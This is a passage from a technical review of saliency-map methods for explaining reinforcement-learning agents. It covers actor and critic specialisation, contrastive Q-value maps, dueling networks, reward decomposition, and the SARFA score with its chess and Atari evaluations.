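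The measurements in Procgen follow this pattern. The table gives the results for PPO, as changes relative to the features of a shared network.

| Measure | What a high score means | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level identity, $I(Z;L)$ | The features $Z$ reveal which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value, $I(Z;V)$ | The features predict the return that the agent goes on to collect | +37% | +41% |
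| Action taken, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | The features before and after a step reveal which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
| Link between steps, $I(Z;Z')$ | The features make it easy to tell consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The largest difference is in the link between steps. It almost disappears from the actor's features but becomes more than four times as strong in the critic's. This fits the critic's task, because the value of one state depends on the value of the next.

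The rise in value information in the actor is unexpected, because nothing in PPO trains a separate actor to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's features held about 90% of the value information available in the frames, whether or not the networks were separate. The rise therefore came from the frames containing more of this information, rather than from the actor extracting it better. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, which seems to lead the agent into situations where the frames are more informative about value.

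The study covered all 16 Procgen games and four simulated robot tasks from Brax with distracting videos in the background. It used three algorithms: PPO, PPG, which regularly trains the actor's features to predict value as well, and DCPG, a close relative of PPG. Garcin and colleagues report that specialisation occurs throughout, but its strength varies. With PPO, the separate actor's features held 52% of the level information available in the frames and the critic's held 88%. With both PPG and DCPG, the figures were 76% and 82%. Only with PPO did the actor hold less level information than the shared network, falling from 65% to 52%. With PPG it rose from 70% to 76%. Training an actor to predict value as well makes its features much more like a critic's.

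Separated PPO outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the advantage of separate networks did not come only from size. However, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that separation doesn't always help much unless the agent also collects data on a large scale.

### How far ahead the discount factor makes a critic look

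How much a critic has to encode also depends on the discount factor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. For a constant discount factor $\gamma$, this is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. The horizon for 95% of the weight is 299 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 2,995 steps when it is 0.999. Greydanus and colleagues trained their Atari agents with 0.99. Garcin and colleagues used 0.999, so their critics had to account for rewards about ten times further away.

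A longer horizon does not always make it more important to tell levels apart. The effect depends on when the rewards arrive, as the two Ninja level lengths illustrate:

| Discount factor | One reward of 1 at the end: 24 steps / 50 steps | A reward of 1 at every step: 24 steps / 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 / 0.005 | 9.2 / 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 21.4 / 39.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 23.7 / 48.8 |

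A discount factor close to 1 makes the two levels nearly equal in value when the only reward comes at the end, as in Ninja, because the delay barely discounts that reward. When rewards arrive steadily, as on the assembly line, the same discount factor makes the longer level worth about twice as much as the shorter one. Encoding the level's length is therefore much more useful for predicting return in the second kind of game.

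Long horizons also seem to make good features harder to learn. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on simulated robots and found that a critic discount factor of 1 usually lowered performance. To test whether noisier returns were the cause, they gave the critic extra sampled outcomes for each state, which should reduce the noise. The extra samples did little harm with a discount factor of 0.99, but caused a significant drop in performance in four of six tasks with a factor of 1. They infer that the critic's estimates had become worse for states outside its training data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also warns that a discount factor close to 1 raises the risk of overfitting.

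There is some direct evidence that a saliency map changes with how far ahead the network predicts reward. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) retrained Q-networks to predict a separate reward for each of the next 40 steps and one for everything later, instead of a single total. These outputs add up to the Q-value. In a Breakout frame, the Grad-CAM map for the reward one step ahead centred on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks.

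The Q-value is the sum of these outputs, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and an ordinary saliency map of a Q-value mixes near and distant rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Towers and colleagues used, the first 40 steps contain only a third of the total discount weight. If rewards arrive steadily, most of the Q-value therefore comes from rewards later than those with separate outputs. Their example is a single frame from an agent without an actor, so it shows that the horizon can change what is salient, but it doesn't show that actors and critics differ in this way.

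### From features to pixels

Garcin and colleagues measured what information the features contain but did not compute saliency maps. The idea that a critic's map should cover more of the screen is therefore still an inference.

The assembly line example shows how the inference can fail. If the critic has to count the parts on the line, its map will probably cover the whole line, while the actor's map covers only the part under inspection. Suppose the screen also displays the number of parts left. The critic could use that number and ignore the line. Its features would contain the same information as before, but its map would shrink to a few pixels and might be narrower than the actor's. Many video games have similar displays, such as scores, timers and the oxygen bar in Seaquest.

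A wide map can also come from very little information. Whether the background is black or blue is one bit of information, but thousands of pixels carry it, and a gradient map might spread saliency over all of them. The blur method could miss this dependence completely, because blurring a plain colour doesn't change it. Even with a patterned background, blurring one patch leaves the cue intact everywhere else. The two methods could therefore give opposite impressions of how diffuse this critic's map is.

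The figures for features also don't show which of the stored information an output uses. The actor's features in PPO held about 90% of the available value information, but the final layer may give that information no weight when it computes the action logits. A saliency map of the logits would then not reflect it.

A better test would compute actor and critic maps on the same frames for agents with shared and separate networks. The frames should be the same because Garcin and colleagues found that separating the networks changes which situations the agent gets into. It would also be useful to include the critic of Liu and colleagues, which receives the level's index directly. That critic no longer needs the scenery to identify the level, so its map should give the background less weight even if its value estimates are just as accurate.

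The best-known Atari maps are a weak test of specialisation because they come from networks whose actor and critic share features. If sharing forces the features into a compromise, as Garcin and colleagues argue, these maps may understate how much a separate actor and critic would differ. Breakout also starts every game with the same wall, so its critic has no levels to tell apart, unlike the critic in the Ninja example. Any difference between the two Breakout maps must come from something else, such as how many bricks are left or how close the ball is to breaking through.

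## The case for explaining an action by differences between Q-values

A critic's estimate V is one number for each state, whichever action the agent takes next. A map of V can therefore help explain what makes a state good, but not why the agent steered left. A map of Q(s, left) is only slightly more helpful, because it shows what makes the state good for an agent about to steer left, and most of those things would be just as good if the agent were about to steer right.

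A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, $a^*$. The average that defines $V(s)$ then gives all its weight to that action, so $V(s) = Q(s,a^*)$ and the saliency maps of the two are identical. The proposed remedy is to map the difference between $Q(s,a^*)$ and the Q-value of a foil, an alternative action that the agent could have taken.

Explaining an action by differences between Q-values draws on research into how people explain things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why their barn caught fire. "Because it had oxygen in it" is true but useless, since nearby buildings that did not burn had oxygen too. A lit cigarette in the hay is a better answer. A good explanation cites a cause that is missing from the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, so the same event can have different explanations for different foils.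 *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies this to a vehicle that takes road A. The implied question is why it took road A instead of another route, and the answer may be that the other route was slower. Like the oxygen in the barn, anything on the screen that raises every Q-value by the same amount does not explain why an agent chose one action over another.

### What the subtraction removes

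Because $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$, subtracting the Q-values of two actions $a$ and $b$ removes V, and the same is true of their gradients:

$$\nabla_s Q(s,a) - \nabla_s Q(s,b) = \nabla_s A(s,a) - \nabla_s A(s,b)$$

Anything that shifts all the Q-values equally cancels when one is subtracted from another. This also holds for perturbation saliency: if blurring a region lowers both Q-values by 2, their difference does not change and the region scores zero.

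The subtraction has to come before any absolute value or square. Suppose a rock on the road raises Q(left) by 1 and lowers Q(right) by 1. Separate maps of the absolute or squared changes mark the rock equally strongly, so subtracting one map from the other cancels the mark, even though the rock changes the difference between the Q-values by 2.

Integrated gradients also work on a difference. Let $D(x) = Q(x,a) - Q(x,b)$ for an input $x$, and let $x'$ be the baseline input. Completeness then gives

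$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = D(x) - D(x')$$

The attributions add up to the change in the agent's preference between the baseline and the actual screen. They add up to the preference itself only if the two actions have equal Q-values at the baseline, which a black screen does not guarantee.

Subtracting one Q-value from another can matter a lot when the gap between them is small compared with their size. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 and an average action gap (the best Q-value minus the second-best) of only 0.04, using an agent trained with double DQN, a version of Q-learning that reduces overestimated values. Suppose that blurring one region lowers every Q-value by 1%, or 0.15, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Blurring another region lowers only the best Q-value, by 0.04, which is enough to remove the agent's preference. The first region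 scores 14 times as high as the second in a perturbation map of the best Q-value, but almost nothing in a map of the difference between the best two Q-values.

### A driving example

An invented example with four features makes the effect easier to follow. The features are the score display $s$, a distant car $h$, a car just ahead $c$ and a barrier on the right $d$. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when removed. The Q-values share a common part, $V = 10 + 3s - 2h$, and are

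$$Q(\text{left}) = V + c \qquad Q(\text{stay}) = V \qquad Q(\text{right}) = V + 0.5 - d$$

With all four features present, the Q-values are 12 for left, 11 for stay and 10.5 for right, so a greedy agent goes left. The table shows half the squared change in each output when one feature is removed.

| Feature removed | Q(left) | Q(left) − Q(stay) | Q(left) − Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
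| Distant car | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car just ahead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Barrier on the right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the map of Q(left), the score has the highest saliency, and the car just ahead is third, with a much lower value. In both maps of differences, the score and the distant car have zero saliency. For a greedy agent, the Q(left) column is also the critic's map, because the true state value then equals the highest Q-value, which is Q(left) = 12.

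A contrastive map also depends on the choice of foil, so an action has no single contrastive map. The barrier has no bearing on why the agent went left instead of staying in its lane, but it matters as much as the car ahead in explaining why the agent did not go right. In an Atari game with 18 actions, each choice has 17 possible foils. The second-best action is a natural default, but it may be nearly the same as the best one, such as moving left while firing instead of just moving left. The SARFA score does not require a foil because it compares the chosen action with all the others at once.

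Integrated gradients give the same ranking but keep the signs. With all features absent as the baseline, the attributions for Q(left) − Q(right) are 1 for the car ahead and 1 for the barrier. They add up to 2 because the agent goes from preferring right by 0.5 at the baseline to preferring left by 1.5.

Removing a feature that is bright on the saliency map may not change the agent's decision. Removing the barrier cuts left's lead in Q-value over right from 1.5 to 0.5, so the agent still goes left. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which change the input until the output changes, from contrastive ones, which compare the chosen action with another.

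The distant car scores zero here only because it affects every action equally. If moving left now made it easier to overtake that car later, the car would raise Q(left) more than Q(stay), and the contrastive map would highlight it. A contrastive map can therefore reflect future reward, but only the part that depends on which action the agent takes now.

### Two traps in the dueling network

A dueling network has an output for each action's advantage, so it might seem to offer contrastive maps for free. The way it combines its two branches complicates this. For $n$ actions, Wang and colleagues compute

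$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat V(s) + \hat A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \hat A(s,b)$$

Averaging both sides over the actions cancels the advantage terms and leaves

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

The first problem is that the value branch outputs the plain average of the Q-values, so actions that the agent would never take count as much as the best one. In the driving example it would output 11.17 instead of the greedy state value of 12, and its map would mark the barrier on the right, although a greedy agent would not go there. The offset from the greedy state value varies from state to state, so it has its own gradient and affects the map. Wang and colleagues describe this offset as a constant, but it is constant only across actions.

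"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" also tests subtracting the largest advantage instead of the mean, which makes the value output equal the best Q-value. It uses the mean because that made training more stable.

The second problem is in the advantage branch. Adding the same amount $k(s)$ to every raw advantage also adds it to their mean, so the Q-values stay the same. Training on Q-values therefore doesn't determine $k(s)$, but a map of the raw output $\hat A(s,a^*)$ includes its gradient. If every raw advantage contained the term $2s$, the map would mark the score display even though the score has no influence on the choice.

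Wang and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the mean before computing the Enduro advantage map. If they did, the map compares the best action with the average of all the actions; otherwise, it may include a term common to all the actions and is not strictly contrastive. The nearly blank map of the empty road is also less informative than it looks, because it covers only one action, and the other actions' outputs may still depend on the screen. Subtracting two outputs of the advantage branch before computing the map solves these problems, because $\hat A(s,a) - \hat A(s,b)$ exactly equals $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b)$.

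An actor's logits can also contain a common term that has no effect on the choice, and subtraction removes it too:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = z_a - z_b$$

A map of the difference between two logits shows what makes the actor favour one action over the other. This is useful for actor-critic agents whose critic estimates only V, because they have no Q-values to subtract. Someone could train a separate Q-network for such an agent and map the differences between its Q-values, but those maps would show why the new network gives one action a higher value, and the actor does not use that network to choose actions.

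### From objects to reward types

Early maps of Q-values were not contrastive. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) find the objects on the screen by matching them with stored pictures. They then paint over one object at a time in the background colour and record the effect on the chosen action's Q-value:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

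Here $s_o$ is the screen without the object. The score keeps its sign, so $w$ is positive for an object that raises the expected return and negative for one that lowers it. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper, proposes the same maps.

An object that is equally good for every action can still get a high saliency score. Subtracting the object's score for a foil (an alternative action) from its score for the chosen action would fix this. It would take almost no extra computation, because a Q-network returns the Q-values of all actions in one run.

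Iyer and colleagues tested with 40 people whether object saliency maps help to predict an agent's next move in Ms Pacman. Half the participants saw three screenshots from just before the move, and the other half saw three maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in one scene with a cherry to the left and dots below. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down for the dots. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the map group did worse elsewhere because it could not clearly identify the objects or see the surroundings. Another possible reason is that a single Q-value is a poor guide to a choice between directions, but the study didn't test this because no group saw maps of differences between Q-values.

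*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), does explain differences, although in terms of reward instead of pixels. The agent learns a separate Q-value, $Q_c$, for each type of reward $c$, such as fuel costs or a bonus for landing safely. These add up to the ordinary Q-value, so a preference splits into one part per type:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_c \Delta_c, \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

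When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation". This includes the smallest set of positive parts that outweighs all the negative ones. If the parts are 5, 3, 1, −5.5 and −0.5, the negative parts total −6, so the explanation keeps 5 and 3. It also includes the smallest set of negative parts that shows why both are needed. Here that is −5.5 alone, because it would outweigh the 5 without the 3.

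*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an Atari agent that moved left instead of moving left and firing. The part of the reward linked to a gopher was 0.396 higher for moving left without firing, and the part linked to the ground was 0.047 lower, so the gopher part is enough to explain the preference.

In the simulated game Lunar Lander, the agent landed well, but the breakdown showed that the rewards for landing safely hardly affected its decisions. Near the landing pad, the agent preferred firing its main engine to doing nothing, mostly because of shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, which designers add to make learning easier. A person would expect the main reason to be the risk of a crash.

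Such explanations are only as reliable as the separate Q-values. HRA, one of the three training methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compared, learns each reward type's Q-values as if the agent would pursue only that type afterward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The breakdown by reward type showed that its Q-values also included gold it could collect by not ending the episode, but its policy never collected that gold. The explanation correctly described the estimates, but would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast of the agent's behavior.

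In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) computed a saliency map for each reward type's Q-value to show which parts of the screen influenced it. They tested the maps on 124 people with no training in AI, who watched an agent choose which of several objects to attack in a simple strategy game. Each participant saw either the maps, a bar chart of the Q-values by reward type, both, or neither, and then described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither.

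The maps and bars helped participants notice different things. The agent's Q-values included large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the maps. Anderson and colleagues mapped each Q-value separately and left viewers to compare the actions themselves. Mapping $\Delta_c$ instead would show which objects make one action better than another for a given type of reward.

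According to Saulières, 8 of the 10 surveyed works that explain an action through expected reward use this kind of breakdown. Others divide Q-values by the type of future state, or draw belief maps of the states the agent expects to reach. A more recent system, *TalkToAgent* (2025), has a language model rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each type of reward separately. The system then splits the Q-value both by type of reward and by when the reward is expected. Subtracting one action's parts from another's would show whether an action is better because of its immediate or later reward, which a map of V cannot show.

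### Using the foil as the baseline

Integrated gradients normally need a baseline such as a black screen. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, avoid this by using the foil itself. Their agent first predicts, for each action, the future totals of several features that people have chosen, such as the damage to each base in a strategy game. A second network, $C$, combines these predictions into a Q-value. If $F_i(s,a)$ is the prediction for feature $i$, then

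$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\big[F_i(s,a) - F_i(s,b)\big]$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is the average derivative of $C$ with respect to feature $i$ along the straight path from the foil's predictions to the chosen action's. Because the path starts at the foil, the features' contributions add up to the whole preference, without a remainder from an arbitrary baseline. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it has this property. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are types of reward and $C$ adds them up.

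The agent has to use these predictions to choose its actions, because otherwise a difference between them might have nothing to do with its preference. Agents built this way performed about as well as ordinary Q-networks in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and as well or better in a strategy game with two lanes to defend.

Some of the explanations revealed mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was near the right end of the track, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image of that state, it should have pushed right, but it still preferred left, according to the explanation because of the pole's angle. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left end was.

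In the strategy game, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend itself, but it bought a single building and lost. It chose this over a stronger defence because of the damage it expected to do in the top lane. The explanation included the benefit of defending the bottom lane, but the agent gave that benefit too little weight, probably because it had never lost to such an attack in training.

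These comparisons are easier to interpret than a heat map, but someone has to supply the features, and the comparisons explain a choice only in terms of predicted outcomes. Finding out which parts of the screen influence those predictions would require another saliency map, computed for a predicted difference. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes Q-value differences directly to features of the current state using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

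Explaining one choice at a time can also miss problems that lie in a pattern of choices. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, and only the pattern needs explaining. They propose measuring how strongly a policy shows a pattern and then explaining why that number is high. This extends the question "Why this action and not that one?" from single decisions to recurring behaviour. They have not yet built a method for producing these explanations.

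### Small differences between large estimates

The main objection to all of these methods is that Q-values are estimates, and the difference between two of them may be smaller than their errors. Suppose each Q-value in Seaquest has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, or 1% of the average value. If the errors for two actions are independent, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.21, five times the average action gap. A contrastive map might then mostly show which parts of the input affect the errors.

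Errors far smaller than this can change the agent's choice. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) points out that an error of a given size can change the greedy action only if the action gap is at most twice that size, because the best action's value may be underestimated by that amount and its rival's overestimated by the same amount. For a gap of 0.04, an error of 0.02 is enough. Training does not specifically target such errors. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that the usual squared-error loss may lead to similar errors across states, even though action gaps can differ by orders of magnitude.

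The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If the two errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$, the error of the difference is

$$\sigma_D = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the errors in two Q-values have a correlation of 0.99, the error in their difference falls from 0.21 to 0.02 in the Seaquest example, half the average gap. Some correlation is likely because the same network computes both Q-values from mostly shared features. In a dueling network, any error in the value branch is the same for every action, so it cancels. Wang and colleagues say this design protects the choice of action from small amounts of noise. Subtracting Q-values therefore removes shared errors along with shared value, and the objection is weaker when more of the error is shared.

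Another reply is that the agent acts on its estimates, including their errors. If an error makes it steer left, a map of what the error depends on is the right explanation. The Cart Pole explanation was useful because the agent's estimates were wrong. The errors are a problem when someone uses the map to judge what actually matters in the game. Shi and colleagues limit their method to fully trained policies because partly trained agents struggle to estimate Q-values accurately.

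This reply doesn't fully hold for gradient maps, because a small error can still change steeply from one pixel to the next, so two agents with nearly the same Q-values could have quite different contrastive maps. Training several agents from different random starting points and comparing their maps on the same frames would show how serious the problem is.

A small gap also means that choosing the wrong action reduces the expected return only slightly. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) and *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) both make this point about an agent's performance. This is a reason to show the size of the gap next to the map, though it doesn't make the map any more reliable. If the gap is tiny, "the agent had almost no preference" may explain the choice better than any pattern of bright pixels.

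Researchers can also train agents to have larger action gaps. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduces training rules that widen the gap without changing which action is best, and reports that they considerably improved performance. *Smoothing Advantage Learning* (2022) also states that a wider gap makes the ranking of actions more robust to errors, but adds that such training can produce incorrect gap values. A contrastive map of an agent trained this way would be less affected by noise, but it would no longer explain the difference in expected return.

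## A saliency score that isolates one chosen action, and its tests

Mapping the difference between two Q-values requires choosing a second action as the foil, and a chess position often has dozens of legal moves. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a perturbation score that needs no foil because it compares the agent's action with all the alternatives at once. SARFA uses an agent's Q-values but no gradients, so it also works for programs that are not neural networks.

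### The chess move Bb6

In the main example, the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. There the bishop attacks Black's rook and queen at once, protected by a white knight on a4. The white queen, on d1, plays no part in this tactic. But White would be much worse off without its queen after any move, so removing it greatly changes both V and the Q-value of Bb6. A value map like that of Greydanus and colleagues and the object saliency score of Iyer and colleagues therefore both mark the queen.

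Puri and colleagues want a map of an action to have two properties, specificity and relevance. Specificity means that a feature scores highly only if removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen action more than the Q-values of the others. The knight on a4 meets this condition, unlike the queen. Relevance means that a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the Q-values of other actions. In their example, removing a black pawn on c6 makes the alternative move Bb4 better but doesn't change the value of Bb6.

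The pawn is a debatable example. Someone who asks why Stockfish did not play Bb4 would want to know about the pawn, and a map of Q(Bb6) − Q(Bb4) would mark it. SARFA is meant to show what supports Bb6, and it discounts things that only make another move worse.

### From Q-values to one score

Let $a^*$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with one feature removed or blurred. SARFA first applies a softmax to the Q-values, which gives each action a share of a total of 1:

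$$P(s,a^*) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a^*)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,a^*) - P(s',a^*)$$

The drop in the chosen action's share, $\Delta p$, measures specificity. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged, so $\Delta p$ is zero for a feature that affects all actions equally.

To measure relevance, SARFA applies a second softmax to the remaining actions only:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq a^*} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

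It then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare these shares before and after the change:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq a^*} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ is 1 if the remaining actions keep their relative shares, and it approaches 0 as those shares change more. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

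$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Under an ordinary average, a feature with no effect on any action would score 0.5, because its $K$ is 1.

For small changes, SARFA is close to the contrastive maps of the previous section. If $\Delta Q(a)$ is the drop in the Q-value of action $a$, then

$$\Delta p \approx P(s,a^*)\Big[\Delta Q(a^*) - \sum_a P(s,a)\,\Delta Q(a)\Big]$$

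The term in brackets is the difference between the chosen action and a weighted average of all the actions, so the average replaces the foil.

The relevance term $K$ matters mainly for features that strongly affect the chosen action's share. If $\Delta p$ is 0.01, lowering $K$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the score only from 0.020 to 0.018. If $\Delta p$ is 0.5, the same change reduces the score from 0.67 to 0.17. With only two actions, $K$ has no effect, because the single remaining action always has a share of 1.

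The formula does not suit features that count against the chosen action. Removing such a feature raises the action's share, which makes $\Delta p$ negative, and the score is undefined if $K = -\Delta p$. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1 and do not discuss this case.

### The driving example and the scale of Q

In the driving example from the previous section, the Q-values are 12 for left, 11 for stay and 10.5 for right, so left has a softmax share of 0.63. The table shows the effect of removing each feature. The last column repeats the calculation with the action-specific parts of the Q-values multiplied by ten.

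| Feature removed | Δp | K | SARFA score | Score with action-specific terms × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car just ahead | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Barrier on the right | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The score display and the distant car disappear from the map, as they should. The car ahead scores nearly twice as high as the barrier, whereas the two were equal in the map of Q(left) − Q(right). This is mostly because the car affects the comparison with both alternatives and the barrier affects only one. The relevance term $K$ hardly contributes, since setting it to 1 would only raise the barrier's score from 0.215 to 0.218.

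Multiplying the action-specific terms by ten changes no decisions, because the actions keep the same ranking in every state, but it raises the ratio of the car's score to the barrier's from about 2 to about 50. The lead of "left" is now so large that its share stays above 0.99 when the barrier is removed, whereas removing the car makes "left" and "stay" equal. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten would have the same effect on the map, because it multiplies all the Q-values by ten.

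Very small gaps cause a different problem, because they make all the scores in a map tiny and leave $K$ with almost no influence on them. Wang and colleagues measured an average action gap of 0.04 in Seaquest. If an agent has 18 actions and 17 of them tie at 0.04 below the best, the best action's share is 0.058, and removing its whole lead lowers the share only to 0.056. Dividing the Q-values by a constant before the softmax would adjust for scale, but someone would have to choose the constant. An actor's logits don't have this problem, because the agent itself converts them into probabilities with a softmax.

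### Chess players, experts and Stockfish

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each puzzle came with either no saliency map or one of three kinds.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
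| Iyer method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper gives no error bars. If all 40 players attempted every puzzle and each condition had a quarter of the 600 attempts, SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no map would be nearly three standard errors. That overstates the certainty somewhat, because attempts by the same player or at the same puzzle are not independent. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but by its own figures, players with those maps did far worse.

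The maps explained moves that Stockfish had already found, so a good map worked as a hint. Players who did worse with a map than without one were probably misled by it. These results are good evidence that SARFA picks out pieces that matter to the solution, but not evidence that the other maps misrepresent Stockfish's evaluation. Removing the white queen changes that evaluation, so a map of V that marks the queen is accurate, even if it doesn't help players find Bb6.

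In a second test, three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Puri and colleagues kept the pieces that at least two experts had marked and compared the methods with ROC curves. An ROC curve shows, for every cut-off score, the share of these pieces that a map catches and the share of other pieces it includes by mistake. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. SARFA scored 0.92, higher than both older methods.

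The harmonic mean also agreed with the experts better than $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, or the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two. The relevance term therefore helps in chess, although it had little effect in the driving example. The area remained 0.92 when Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts had not marked, and when they removed one that SARFA had not marked.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that the expert test measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the agent. A program can find the right move for reasons that no expert would give. The objection is especially strong here because Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10, which searches through possible continuations and evaluates them with a heuristic rather than a neural network. Neither chess test therefore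 measured whether SARFA shows what a network's output depends on. Puri and colleagues also include maps for a trained chess network, but only as an illustration.

Some of the maps are persuasive. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7. Black's king has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a white bishop guards the king's escape square. The map marks the queen, the rook and the bishop. In another position, the maps of the three best moves differ as they should. Only the map of Qd4, a move that protects a pawn on g7, marks that pawn.

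The queen sacrifice also shows a gap in the formula. Removing the queen makes its move illegal, so the move has no Q-value in the altered position and $\Delta p$ is undefined. The map marks the queen anyway, so the software must treat the moving piece as a special case.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge three other limits. SARFA only removes things, so it can't show that an empty square matters. Removing a piece may create a position that could never occur in a game. SARFA also tests features one at a time, which can hide their joint effect. If either of two knights is enough to protect a bishop, removing one changes little, so both may score near zero even though the move would fail if both were removed.

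### Agents without Q-values

Puri and colleagues write that they assume access to the agent's Q-values in all their experiments. But for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, they used the pre-trained agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which output action logits and a state value but no Q-values.

*Explain Your Move* does not specify what replaced Q. The logits most likely did, because they are the network's only raw outputs with one number per action. If so, $P(s,a^*)$ is the actor's probability of choosing $a^*$, and the SARFA map is an action-specific actor map. It would differ from the actor map of Greydanus and colleagues because raising every logit equally would not affect it. But it would contain no information about expected reward, and the Atari examples would not show how SARFA performs on a critic.

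The evidence from these games is also limited. Puri and colleagues took frames from the repository of Greydanus and colleagues, used the same blur, and judged by eye that the SARFA maps were more focused. Because the agents and perturbations were the same, the comparison shows that changing the score alone can make a map look more focused. The examples don't establish whether the extra regions in the older maps were irrelevant to the agent's choice.

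The Go example uses MiniGo, a trained neural network. Black has to save three stones in the top left corner and starts to surround the four white stones that threaten them. The Greydanus method marks almost every stone on the board, and the Iyer method marks only a few. SARFA marks the four white stones and the black stones around them that could help to capture them. SARFA's map fits the purpose of the move well, but the example covers only one position.

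Huber and colleagues later used SARFA with Atari agents that output Q-values. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score, though every other method they tested regularly did. The driving example predicts this for a feature that raises every Q-value about equally.

However, their appendix sets $K$ to the KL divergence, not to $1/(1 + D_{KL})$. This would reverse the relevance term, so in the driving example the car ahead would score 0 and the barrier 0.12. If their code uses the printed formula, their SARFA results are for a different method. The in-game score would still get no saliency, because its $\Delta p$ is close to zero.

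### Scoring a blur by the change in advantage

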